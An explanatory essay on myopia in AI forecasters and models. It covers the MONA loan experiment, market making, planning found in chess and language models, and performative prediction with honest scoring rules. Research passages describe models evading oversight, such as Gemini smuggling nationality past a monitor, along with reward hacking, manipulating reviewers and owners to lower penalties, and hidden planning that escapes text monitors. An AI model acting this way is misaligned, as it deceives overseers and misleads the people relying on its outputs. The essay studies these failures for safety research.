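In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the episode boundary moves and the rewards stay the same. They trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to process invented loan applications in two steps. First it summarised each application, and a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. Then it accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. They built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) only 70% of the time. The model received +1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so without using nationality it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

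Step-wise training used only each step's own reward to train the model on that step. In episode-wise training, the reward for the decision also shaped how the model wrote the summary. The team ran each method five times. The episode-wise models scored above 0.4, which required them to hide information about nationality in the summary. The monitor did not detect this, and its penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. In one case, the model wrote that a Welsh applicant had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same income and expenses left very little to spare. The step-wise models scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to their decisions.

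Neither method rewarded the model for how it would do on the next applicant, so both satisfied per-episode myopia. This did not prevent the smuggling, because both steps of it took place within one episode. A forecaster that first summarises the evidence and then states a probability could do something similar if its trainer treats the two stages as one episode.

The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of the boundary. When the researchers replaced the decision step with a fixed model, the model trained episode-wise first learned a trick that needed little coordination between the steps, and only later one that needed more. In one run they also accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The episode-wise model still avoided mentioning nationality, perhaps because it tended not to even before training. The model's existing habits may therefore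 explain some of the results.

In a 2025 interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, the podcast host Daniel Filan raised a related doubt about a companion experiment on writing code. Step-wise training doesn't reward the first half of a trick for making the second half possible, but it doesn't necessarily penalise that first half either. If a suspicious first step scores as well as an innocent one, the outcome depends on which the model tends to try. Lindner replied that both methods used the same grader, and that overseers will usually give a strange-looking step a slightly lower score.

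MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful a step will be later, which the trainer adds to that step's immediate reward. A system can therefore learn to take steps with distant benefits even though it is trained on each step's own score alone. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the approval must be based on the overseer's prediction, not on what actually follows. When they let a fixed model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval, the smuggling returned, even with step-wise training.

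They also describe a compromise in which each decision counts a fixed number of upcoming scores. Unlike an ordinary episode, this window moves forward with every decision, so a forecaster that counts the scores for today's and tomorrow's questions never reaches a last day on which an honest forecast would score best. Scores outside the window can also still affect today's forecast, because the best forecast today depends on what the forecaster will do tomorrow, which depends in turn on a score from the day after. The researchers expect the effect to be milder than that of optimising over the whole episode, but hard to predict.

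### Predicting where a person will end up

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a forecaster that receives a separate score for each step, based on an outcome several steps later. One model, the predictor, forecasts what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure. Another model, the adversary, writes an argument meant to move the person's view as far as possible from that forecast. The two models repeat these steps until the forecasts stop changing. The trainer scores each forecast against the person's final view, then keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

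The name comes from a comparison with betting markets. The predictor sets a price, and the adversary profits by moving it. If a trader who can present any argument finds none that shifts the price, the price already reflects all of them.

Suppose the question is whether the dam will fail by 2056. The predictor starts at 0.25. The adversary produces a clean inspection report, and the predictor moves to 0.12. A soil survey brings it to 0.10, no further argument changes it, and the person also settles on 0.10. If the trainer uses squared distance, the three penalties are 0.0225, 0.0004 and 0. The trainer can apply all three the same afternoon, because it is again scoring the predictions against a person's opinion.

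One reader asked what the procedure's predictor would do with a question that takes far longer to settle than any in its training, such as someone in 1690 asking whether liberal democracy was a good idea. The predictor might have learned to forecast the person's view once it settles, or their view after a fixed number of rounds. Both would get the same scores in training if every training question settled before that many rounds had passed. Hubinger said he would count the second as a failure of the learned objective, but he couldn't say what a real model would do.

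The proposal requires both models to be per-step myopic. An adversary that cared about later rewards could release its information in small pieces to collect more reward in total, whereas a myopic one should immediately present everything that moves the forecast in its favor.

Rohin Shah objected that counting only the current score might not ensure this. Suppose a person wants to know how many of a million coin flips came up heads but can look at only one coin per round, and counts each unseen coin as half a head. If the predictor gave the true total immediately and never changed it, the adversary would earn nothing. If the adversary instead always reveals one random coin per round, and the predictor has adapted to that, each coin shifts the forecast by about half a head and the adversary earns something every round. The adversary therefore scores higher at each step under the policy that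 drags the procedure out.

Hubinger replied that he wouldn't call this adversary myopic. He defines myopia as choosing the best action for the current score while taking the predictor as given and ignoring how one's own policy may have shaped it. The weights w(n, i) can't distinguish the adversary from an agent that is myopic in this sense, because only the current reward counts for both.

### Is per-step myopia easier to check?

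Hubinger considers the separate scores a major advantage, because he suspects that per-step myopia is easier to verify than per-episode myopia. He compares his proposal with debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Debaters have to plan several turns ahead, so the most a trainer can require is that they care only about the current debate. A debater that cared about later debates might behave well in training to get deployed, and then behave differently.

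Anyone who inspects a debater will find planning whether or not it cares about later debates, and so must work out whether that planning stops at the end of the current one. A model that is myopic per step should not plan across steps at all, so the inspector need only detect "the existence of multi-step optimization, rather than its extent". Hubinger suggests that a person do this during training, with help from the predictor and from tools for examining a model's internal workings, and that the trainer penalise non-myopia as soon as it begins to appear.

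The argument works well for the linked questions. A forecaster whose episode lasts a month and one whose episode lasts a year both calculate how today's forecast will affect later scores, and they differ only in how far ahead they calculate. A per-step myopic forecaster doesn't do this calculation.

But a good forecast about the dam may require multi-step optimisation of another kind. Each year the owner will decide whether to pay for repairs, weighing costs over decades. To predict those decisions, the forecaster may have to work out the owner's cheapest maintenance plan. An inspector would then find a thirty-year optimisation inside a forecaster whose only objective is to minimise today's penalty. Hubinger's predictor raises a similar difficulty, since it has to anticipate a series of arguments that the adversary will choose to move its forecasts. If the inspector treats every such finding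 as a violation, the trainer will penalise the forecaster for reasoning it needs.

The inspector could ask a narrower question, which is whether the forecaster chooses its answer to improve its own later scores. This keeps some of the advantage of Hubinger's question because it still has a yes-or-no answer, whereas per-episode myopia also requires the inspector to establish which later scores count. But it is harder to answer than Hubinger's question, because the forecaster might use the same internal machinery to find the owner's best plan and to find its own. The inspector would have to identify whose decisions the forecaster is optimising and what it does with the result.

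## Is it myopic if it thinks about the distant future?

To lower today's penalty, the dam forecaster may have to work out what the owner will do over the next thirty years. Whether it is still myopic if it does this depends on which of two similar-sounding terms we mean. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* defines cognitive myopia as not thinking about the future at all, a definition no competent long-range forecaster meets. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses "myopic cognition" for a property of what a trained system is internally trying to do, so a forecaster that thinks constantly about 2056 may still have it.

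### Thinking ahead for an immediate score

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses the example of a language model predicting the next move in a chess game. The model's score for that move doesn't depend on anything later in the game. But finding a good move usually requires thinking several moves ahead, so a model that does this will predict a good player's move better.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives an example of the same thing on a smaller scale. A model must predict whether "a" or "an" follows "Someone who handles financial records is". Suppose it assigns 70% to "accountant" as the word after the article, 20% to "bookkeeper" and 10% to "auditor". Then it should give "an" 80% and "a" 20%, so its prediction of the article depends on its prediction of the later word, even if its score depends only on the article. The reader who proposed the toy model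 with two predictors described earlier made the same point, that if predicting the next word requires predicting the one after it, training will push the first predictor to do both.

The dam forecaster is in this position under all five scoring arrangements. If the trainer waits for the event, the forecaster has to consider what will happen by 2056. If the trainer uses an archived answer, the dam's thirty years are already over, but the forecaster knows only how the dam stood in 1995 and has to reason forward from there. So "the future" in the definition has to mean what comes after the forecaster's information, not what comes after today. Otherwise a forecaster could be cognitively myopic throughout its training on old questions and stop being myopic at its first live question, without any change in how it thinks.

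When the verdict is sealed, the forecaster predicts an opinion that already exists, whether the question is single or linked. It could do this without considering the dam, by learning that about a quarter of reviewers are pessimists. But reviewers presumably reach their verdicts by thinking about the dam's next thirty years, so a forecaster that can follow their reasoning will predict their verdicts on different dams more accurately. An open verdict is in the future, if only by a few hours, because the reviewer writes it after reading the forecast.

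The post also describes cognitive myopia in terms of how far ahead a model looks, which makes it a matter of degree. A forecaster that looks one year ahead is then more myopic than one that looks thirty years ahead. The dam forecaster is a poor example of cognitive myopia on either reading.

### Beliefs about 2056 and aims for 2056

Xu and Hubinger describe myopic cognition in terms of an agent's "utility", their word for the learned objective. Roughly, an agent with myopic cognition never gives up utility now for utility later, but they write that it is "currently unclear precisely what myopic cognition is".

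Even the rough idea leaves room for the dam forecaster. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner will repair the dam, which would leave a 5% chance of failure by 2056, and that without repairs the chance of failure would be 55%. Its forecast is

0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.25.

The chance that the owner will repair the dam affects the forecast, but the calculation doesn't require the forecaster to prefer repair or neglect. Similarly, an actuary can estimate when a client will die without hoping for any particular date.

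Xu and Hubinger point out that this definition has its own weakness, because every sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function. A forecaster might choose every number over ten years to frighten the owner into repairs. We could still describe it as getting a utility of 1 each day if it reports the number it did report that day, and 0 otherwise. Under that description, it never gives up anything today for the sake of tomorrow. They conclude that knowing an agent is myopic is never enough to guarantee safety, though they doubt that contrived cases will matter much in practice. To apply the definition, an inspector therefore has to find out which objective the network really has, not just one that fits its behaviour.

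Beliefs and aims may also not stay separate. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, many researchers expect that whatever structures a model needs to predict the answers to hard problems about achieving goals will be non-myopic, especially if the model understands its own situation. If they are right about what training tends to produce, a forecaster with detailed beliefs about 2056 and no aims for 2056 is logically possible but hard to get.

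### Does it matter if the forecaster knows it has readers?

A forecaster's model of the world to 2056 will probably include the forecaster itself, because the dam's owner reads its forecasts and may decide on repairs based on them. Whether accounting for this influence improves its score depends on how it is scored. On an archived question, the forecaster can ignore its influence without hurting its score, because it had no effect on what happened to that dam. If the trainer waits for the event before scoring, ignoring that influence can make the forecast wrong. For example, if publishing the forecast raises the chance of repairs from 60% to 80%, the chance of failure falls to 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.15, but a forecaster that ignored its own influence would still report 0.25.

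*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes, as a compromise, a predictor with a full model of the world but no concept of "me" in it. If the predictor runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico is running an AI project, but it won't conclude that it is that project. It would reason about the project as it would about anything else in the world. In the dam example, such a forecaster might well expect a published forecast to prompt repairs, and allow for them, without connecting that forecast to the number it is about to report.

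One reader of the proposal objected that predicting the world often requires knowing that you affect it, and that nobody can tell in advance whether a trained system will lack a concept of itself. The post's author conceded that one of the three main examples was wrong and called the whole proposal brainstorming. Another exchange under the post distinguished knowing what the system itself is doing from knowing what happens in the world as a result. A system needs both kinds of knowledge to learn that its choices have effects, so a designer could try to block either one.

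A forecaster doesn't become less myopic in Xu and Hubinger's sense just by knowing about its effects. In the linked questions, for example, it could know that reporting 0.45 instead of 0.25 on Monday makes Tuesday's question easier.

| | Gives Tuesday's score no weight | Gives Tuesday's score a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't foresee the effect on Tuesday | reports 0.25 | reports 0.25 |
| Foresees the effect on Tuesday | reports 0.25 | reports 0.45 |

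A forecaster has a reason to exaggerate only if it both foresees the saving and gives it weight. But an ignorant forecaster and a myopic one give the same forecast, so a trainer who sees an honest 0.25 could be relying on ignorance without realising it. That protection would end once the forecaster learned that it had readers. Similarly, *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that oracles (AI systems that only answer questions) have an incentive to use their answers to make the world more predictable if they are judged on accuracy.

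### Two ways to arrive at 25%

A good forecaster might not think about the decades to come, though we have assumed so far that it does. Suppose the trainer uses archived answers, and a quarter of old dams of this type failed within thirty years. A shallow forecaster looks up that fraction and reports 0.25. Another forecaster works through the owner's finances, the likely repairs and the ageing of the concrete, and also reports 0.25. They get the same score, but only the shallow one comes close to cognitive myopia.

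The two forecasters give different forecasts when the case file contains useful information. If the file shows that the owner has already paid for repairs, the simulating forecaster reports 0.05, and if it shows that there will be no repairs, it reports 0.55. The shallow forecaster reports 0.25 every time. If 60% of files show repairs, the average penalty is 0.1275 for the simulating forecaster and 0.1875 for the shallow one, so training on immediate scores favours simulation. But a larger lookup table with a column for repairs would score just as well as the simulation, so someone would have to inspect the forecaster's internal workings to tell which it uses.

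Researchers have studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. This network proposes moves by reading a position and outputting a probability for each legal move. For each position, training adjusts these probabilities to match how often a separate search visited each move. Training therefore scores the network only on the current move, although the search behind that score looked far ahead.

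Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the network looks ahead too or relies on rules of thumb, such as favoring knight forks because of their shape. They took about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the network's top move but hardly affected the weaker version. They then used activation patching, which here meant copying internal activity from a run on the altered board into a run on the original board, one square at a time.

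The square where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. In one layer, patching it reduced the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the current move's destination, reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55. A simple classifier could also predict the following move from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. The researchers chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and don't claim that the network uses it in every position.

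Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves. The signal at that distance was weak and varied greatly with the type of position. The network also considered alternative lines of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often chose the other.

A system can look ahead without the result deciding its answer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers had the winning move but its final output did not. All the signs of look-ahead were present, and in 97% of these puzzles the part of the network that predicts who will win gave the better score to the position after the correct move. The final layers had shifted towards safer-looking play, and when the researchers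 pushed the network's activity the other way, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. A dam forecaster could similarly simulate thirty years correctly and then report something close to the usual rate. It would still not count as cognitively myopic, even though its foresight had barely affected the forecast.

### Planned rhymes

The best-known evidence for language models comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and used it to trace how the features affected one another. They then tested their conclusions by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

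The researchers asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases, usually after rewriting the words before it. In the carrot couplet, the same kind of intervention had no effect at any other position.

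The study has clear limits. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. For the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned or their tools had missed the planning. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they present are successes.

Later work tested open models, which other researchers can check. Hanna and Ameisen argue that reading a future word from a model's internal activity doesn't prove the model is planning. If a model is writing out 0, 2, 4, 6, a classifier could predict the later numbers from that activity, but the model needs no plan to produce them. For planning, Hanna and Ameisen require an internal representation that causes the model both to produce the later word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

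By this standard, the Qwen-3 models tested plan ahead when they write "an" before "accountant". Of the five sizes examined closely, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an" when it should. Suppressing the features for the coming noun made the correct "an" less likely, and boosting them in cases where a model had failed made it more likely. The models had more trouble with couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line could change the couplet's final word, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

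Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive result with a simpler method. They took the average difference in internal activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it at a single position at the end of the first line. With this change, Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing". To check whether the earlier words led to the new rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word and had the model fill in the ending. The model completed altered lines with their target rhyme about as often as it completed ordinary lines with theirs. The team found evidence of planning in all 23 models they tested, from 1 billion parameters up.

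A difference between the two tests may explain some of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and, in their main comparison, kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, so the model could reach the rhyme without help from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the sources of help other than those words.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows why it matters to test whether a model uses the information it represents. In the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models tested, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in 63% of attempts at the most effective layer. The other models switched only when Ma and Rui replaced activity at the end of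 the first line's last word. Those models apparently refer back to that word as they write and don't use the information at the line break.

These studies make it hard to argue that a model scored one token at a time will think only one token ahead. Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after learning to predict text, and its planning might have come from that training. But Maar and colleagues also found planning, though weaker, in models without further training. The planning doesn't show that a model gives weight to later scores, since planning can also improve the prediction of the next word. If a line is likely to end in "rabbit", then "like" is a good prediction for an earlier word, just as "an" is before "accountant". The planning also covers only a few words or a line of verse. None of these experiments examined forecasts, so they don't show whether a model that reports 25% for the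 dam has worked through the decades or remembered a rate.

### Is a standard that every good forecaster fails any use?

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* says that cognitive myopia probably comes with a "significant capabilities handicap". That is a reason to consider dropping it, since a safety property is little help if nobody would want the systems that have it.

The handicap is still useful, because a system that can't represent anything beyond next week can't carry out a plan that depends on 2056, whatever its objective is, so nobody has to find out what that objective is. In the dam example, looking up a rate instead of simulating the future raises the average penalty by 0.06, which a trainer might accept for some purposes. A forecaster with myopic cognition keeps its foresight and the lower penalty, but the trainer has to establish what its objective is and can't do that from its scores.

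Xu and Hubinger suggest a middle option, designing agents that leave out only certain kinds of reasoning, such as reasoning about which time step they might be in. They call this "dumb decision theory". A forecaster could then think about dams in 2056 without considering whether today's question is part of its training. One reader of the post found the idea amusing but was uneasy about a future that depends on keeping AI systems dumb in some ways as they become more capable than people in others.

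Cognitive myopia also provides less assurance if no one can check for it. The post on language models offers no clear way to enforce or verify that a model's internal computation is myopic. Ma and Rui's results show that a model can contain information about the future without using it. Lindsey and colleagues found no plan for some poems, but this may only reflect the limits of their tools. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with model size, so checking a small model gives little evidence about a larger one. They also worry that a model that can plan without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its text.

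A trainer can avoid most of this by writing the shallow forecaster as an ordinary program that looks up how many similar dams have failed. Its source code then shows that it does nothing else. A trained network that gives the same answers doesn't offer that assurance, because it might be reaching the same 25% by simulating the next thirty years.

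## Is it myopic if it ignores what its forecasts cause?

Consequence-blindness limits what can affect a forecaster's choice of answer, whereas cognitive myopia limits what it can think about and so makes its forecasts worse. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* defines consequence-blindness as choosing actions without any regard to their effects on the future. A consequence-blind forecaster may think about the dam's next thirty years, the owner's finances and the habits of the people who will read its number. But it picks that number as if the yardstick, the later questions and the dam itself were unaffected by its choice, so it can't choose 0.45 over 0.25 on the grounds that 0.45 would alarm somebody.

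According to the post, a predictor that is blind to the effects of its predictions loses no capability in theory, since it could still learn to predict any behaviour. But its predictions will be inaccurate when they affect what they describe, and they can still be harmful. If a blind model predicts a power-hungry politician's next move, it will describe a step towards power, though one that serves the politician's aims rather than the model's.

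### Goals about the world, about experience and about outputs

Demski's weights w(n, i) can't represent consequence-blindness, as Demski pointed out when proposing them. They measure how much each reward counts in a decision, but not how the decision raises it. A system that counts only its current reward may still choose a self-fulfilling prediction, which raises that reward by helping to bring about the result the prediction is scored against.

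Hubinger agreed that counting only the current reward was not enough to prevent deception. In a 2019 reply to Demski, he suggested looking at what the system's objective is about, and distinguished three possibilities.

Hubinger listed three kinds of objective, though he doubted that the list was complete. The first is about the state of the world. A forecaster with such an objective might want the trainer's records to show a low penalty, which would give it a reason to influence the reviewer or alter the records. Hubinger thought objectives of this kind lead too easily to unrestricted agency. The second is about the system's own experience, such as receiving low penalties, and could give it a reason to gather resources and run simulations of itself having that experience. The third, which Hubinger wanted, is about the output alone. A forecaster with this objective wants to report the number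 that best fits its evidence and has no further interest in what happens to the number.

Demski liked the distinction but worried that it could fail, because any goal about the world can be restated as a goal about outputs. The restated goal values each possible output by how well the world would go if the system produced it, and the system behaves exactly as before. Demski supposed that Hubinger must mean a sufficiently simple goal. Hubinger replied that he had nearly written "simple", but that simplicity was the wrong measure. He wanted "a function of the output that doesn't go through the consequences of said output".

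Another participant added that "output" has to mean the answer as the program formally defines it. The answer is also a physical pattern in a memory chip, and a system with goals about that chip has goals about part of the physical world.

### A reviewer who reads the forecast first

With the open verdict, a forecaster can exploit the consequences of its forecast on the same day. Suppose a reviewer who has read a forecast of p says yes, the dam will fail, with probability 0.1 + 0.6p. Then 10% of reviewers say yes after a forecast of 0, and 70% say yes after a forecast of 1.

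The expected penalty is still the forecast's inaccuracy, (p − q)², plus the yardstick's unpredictability, q(1 − q). But q, the chance that the yardstick gives a yes, now depends on the forecast, p.

| Forecast p | Chance of yes | (p − q)² | q(1 − q) | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.0036 | 0.1344 | 0.1380 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
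| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.0100 | 0.2400 | 0.2500 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.2100 | 0.3000 |

The only accurate forecast is 0.25, the only one that equals the share of reviewers who say yes after reading it. But the total penalty is 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p², which rises as p goes from 0 to 1, so a forecaster that exploits its influence reports 0. That forecast is inaccurate, because 10% of reviewers still say yes. Compared with reporting 0.25, the inaccuracy adds 0.01 to the penalty, but the reviewers agree much more, which lowers it by 0.0975.

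A blind forecaster ignores how its forecasts affect the reviewers' verdicts. Suppose it starts at 0.50. The trainer collects many verdicts, 40% of which are yes, and refits the forecaster to them, so it reports 0.40. Reviewers who read 0.40 say yes 34% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.34, followed by 0.304 and 0.2824. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.25, where the forecast stops moving. The expected penalty there is 0.1875, nearly twice the exploiting forecaster's.

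Both forecasters are per-step myopic, because each counts only its current score. They differ only in whether they count their effect on the reviewer. With a single sealed verdict or an archived answer, neither affects the reviewer, so both would report 0.25 and the trainer couldn't tell them apart.

The example also shows why Hubinger rejected simplicity as the test. The exploiting forecaster minimises 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p². The blind one takes the probability as fixed at 25% and minimises 0.25 − 0.5p + p². Both are short quadratics in p with no term for reviewers, but deriving the first requires calculating how a reviewer would react to each p.

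### Stable predictors and optimal predictors

Machine-learning researchers study the same split under the name performative prediction. A forecast is performative if it influences what it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

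Let θ stand for a predictor's adjustable numbers, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that predictor, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its loss on a data point Z. A predictor is performatively optimal if

θ_PO = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

It is performatively stable if

θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

In the first formula, changing θ also changes the data, and a forecaster that exploits this effect is optimal. The second formula fixes the data at those the stable predictor produces, and no other θ does better on them. A forecaster that ignores its effect on the data is stable in this sense.

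Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a biased coin and squared error. In a slightly simplified version, a predictor reports 1/2 + θ, and the true chance of heads is then 1/2 + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. The stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal choice is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), so the optimum is further from 50%.

If reviewers reacted more weakly, saying yes with probability 0.2 + 0.2p, then μ would be −0.2 and ε would be 0.2. The stable forecast would still be 0.25, and the optimal one would be about 0.17. Lowering the forecast that far would reduce the penalty by only 0.004. In the original example, the forecast has more influence. There ε is 0.6, so 1 − 2ε is negative and the penalty curve bends downwards. The formula for the optimum no longer applies, and the best forecast is at one end of the scale, in this case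 0.

Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped) and the data don't change too sharply in response to the predictor, and that it can fail to if any of these conditions is missing. For example, if reviewers all say yes when the forecast is 50% or less and no when it is higher, a forecaster refitted to their verdicts jumps between 0 and 1 forever.

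Whether to want the stable or the optimal predictor depends on what the loss is for. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) observe in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable predictors can be far from optimal, and develop methods for finding the optimum directly. Finding the optimum makes sense for a decision-maker whose loss measures something it cares about, such as money lost on bad loans. But the trainer cares about the dam forecaster's penalty only as a sign of accuracy, and the penalty no longer indicates accuracy if the forecaster lowers it by pushing reviewers towards agreement.

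### Stopping the gradient

A trainer can build the blind calculation into the learning rule. In the open verdict, a small increase in p changes the expected penalty at the rate

2(p − q) + 0.6 × (1 − 2p).

The first term is the effect of changing the forecast with the reviewers held fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the reviewers. At p = 0.25 the first term is 0 and the second is 0.3, so ordinary gradient descent on the whole expression would lower the forecast until it reached 0. A stop-gradient leaves terms like the second one out of the update, so the forecast stops at 0.25.

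*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, studies this remedy for oracles that can influence what they predict. A fixed point is a prediction that is still accurate after the forecaster makes it, as 0.25 is here.

Demski's *Partial Agency* treats stop-gradients, myopia and "directionality" as views of one phenomenon. Directionality is the idea that when beliefs and reality disagree, we should change the beliefs. A forecaster can reduce the gap between its forecast and the verdict through a legitimate channel, changing the forecast, or an illegitimate one, changing the verdict. A partial agent optimises through only some of the channels open to it. Another of Demski's examples is an AI system that doesn't interfere with its own off switch.

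Demski had expected partial agency to be an artificial restriction that capable systems would escape, but came to suspect that learning often produces it by default. Suppose a model trained on examples gives a slightly worse answer today that makes tomorrow's question easy. Today's bad score weakens the parts of the model that made tomorrow's question easy, and tomorrow's good score strengthens whatever parts answer that question, including parts that did nothing to make it easy. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem because it explicitly tracks whether a strategy helps later on.

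The researcher Wei Dai replied that this argument covers only later questions. A model could also manipulate the score for its current answer, for instance by outputting text that exploits a software flaw to overwrite the stored label. Hubinger said he would be very surprised if a model acquired that aim, which requires a detailed understanding of the computer it runs on. Dai thought that long enough training on varied enough data might still favour such an aim. Demski accepted that the notions weren't equivalent after all and that myopia might be the weaker condition. The open verdict supports that conclusion and involves no hacking, since the forecaster only has to report a number that the reviewer will read.

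Ignoring the effects of its forecasts doesn't stop a forecaster from making self-fulfilling predictions either. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers respond by withdrawing their money or leaving it in, and the resulting chance of a run equals the forecast at three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper keeps refitting its AI to what readers do, a forecast that starts below 60% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts above 60% climbs to 90%. The AI could help cause a bank run without ever taking its effect on readers into account. Hubinger acknowledged that his output-only objective leaves this possibility open, but he wasn't very concerned as long as nothing was deliberately selecting the worse self-fulfilling prediction.

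### Scoring for honesty when forecasts have effects

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees honesty from a forecaster that considers what its forecasts cause. For every such rule, there are situations where only one forecast is honest and a different one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people's reactions vary, a best-scoring forecast strictly between the extremes is almost never honest.

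They also limit how dishonest it can be. For the squared-error score and a yes-or-no question, the forecast differs from the resulting chance of yes by at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. The example with the weaker reviewers reaches this limit. The optimal forecast of 0.167 produces a 0.233 chance of yes, and the gap of 0.067 equals the influence of 0.2 times the distance of 0.333. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

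For yes-or-no questions, some scores can make the gap as small as the trainer likes, provided the trainer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. These scores penalize mistakes enormously more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained this way might predict well near 67% and badly near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the gap arbitrarily small.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) instead score an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the distribution it induces. For the open verdict, the trainer could show the forecast to two reviewers separately and compute (p − v₁)(p − v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are their verdicts. If they decide independently, the average of this product is (p − q)², which has no term for disagreement among reviewers,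 so the forecaster gains nothing by making them agree. A forecast of 0.25 then has an expected penalty of 0, and a forecast of 0 has one of 0.01. The method needs two independent results to score the forecast against, so it doesn't work when the trainer waits for the event, because the dam fails or survives only once.

Sometimes no forecast can be honest, because giving it makes it wrong. Suppose the owner will repair the dam only if the forecast probability of failure is above 50%, and that the dam will certainly survive with repairs and certainly fail without them. A forecast above 50% then ensures that the dam survives, and any other forecast ensures that it fails. Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasts solve this problem. The forecaster reports a 0% chance of failure if the owner repairs the dam and 100% if not, and both numbers are correct whatever the owner does. They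 call such a target forecast-invariant, because the forecast no longer affects it once the owner's decision is given.

But the forecaster can now influence the decision. We can adapt an example from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) to the dam. Two contractors offer repairs. Half of reviewers would expect a failure after contractor A's work, and three quarters would after B's. The owner hires whichever contractor has the lower forecast, and a reviewer then judges the hired contractor's plan. If the forecaster is honest, the owner hires A and the expected penalty is 0.25. If it instead reports 80% for A and an honest 75% for B, the owner hires B and the expected penalty falls to 0.1875. The forecaster does better by sending the owner to the worse contractor, because reviewers agree more about B.

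Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring each on how much it beats the others. The owner acts on the most favourable forecast for each contractor. If one forecaster falsely reports 80% for A while the other reports 50%, the owner still hires A, and the false forecaster's penalty is 0.09 higher than its rival's. Steering the owner to B would lower both penalties equally, so neither forecaster would improve its score. In toy experiments, models trained with this kind of score did not learn to manipulate. When models had already learned to manipulate, the score removed the behaviour faster than taking away the original incentive did. The main proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities.

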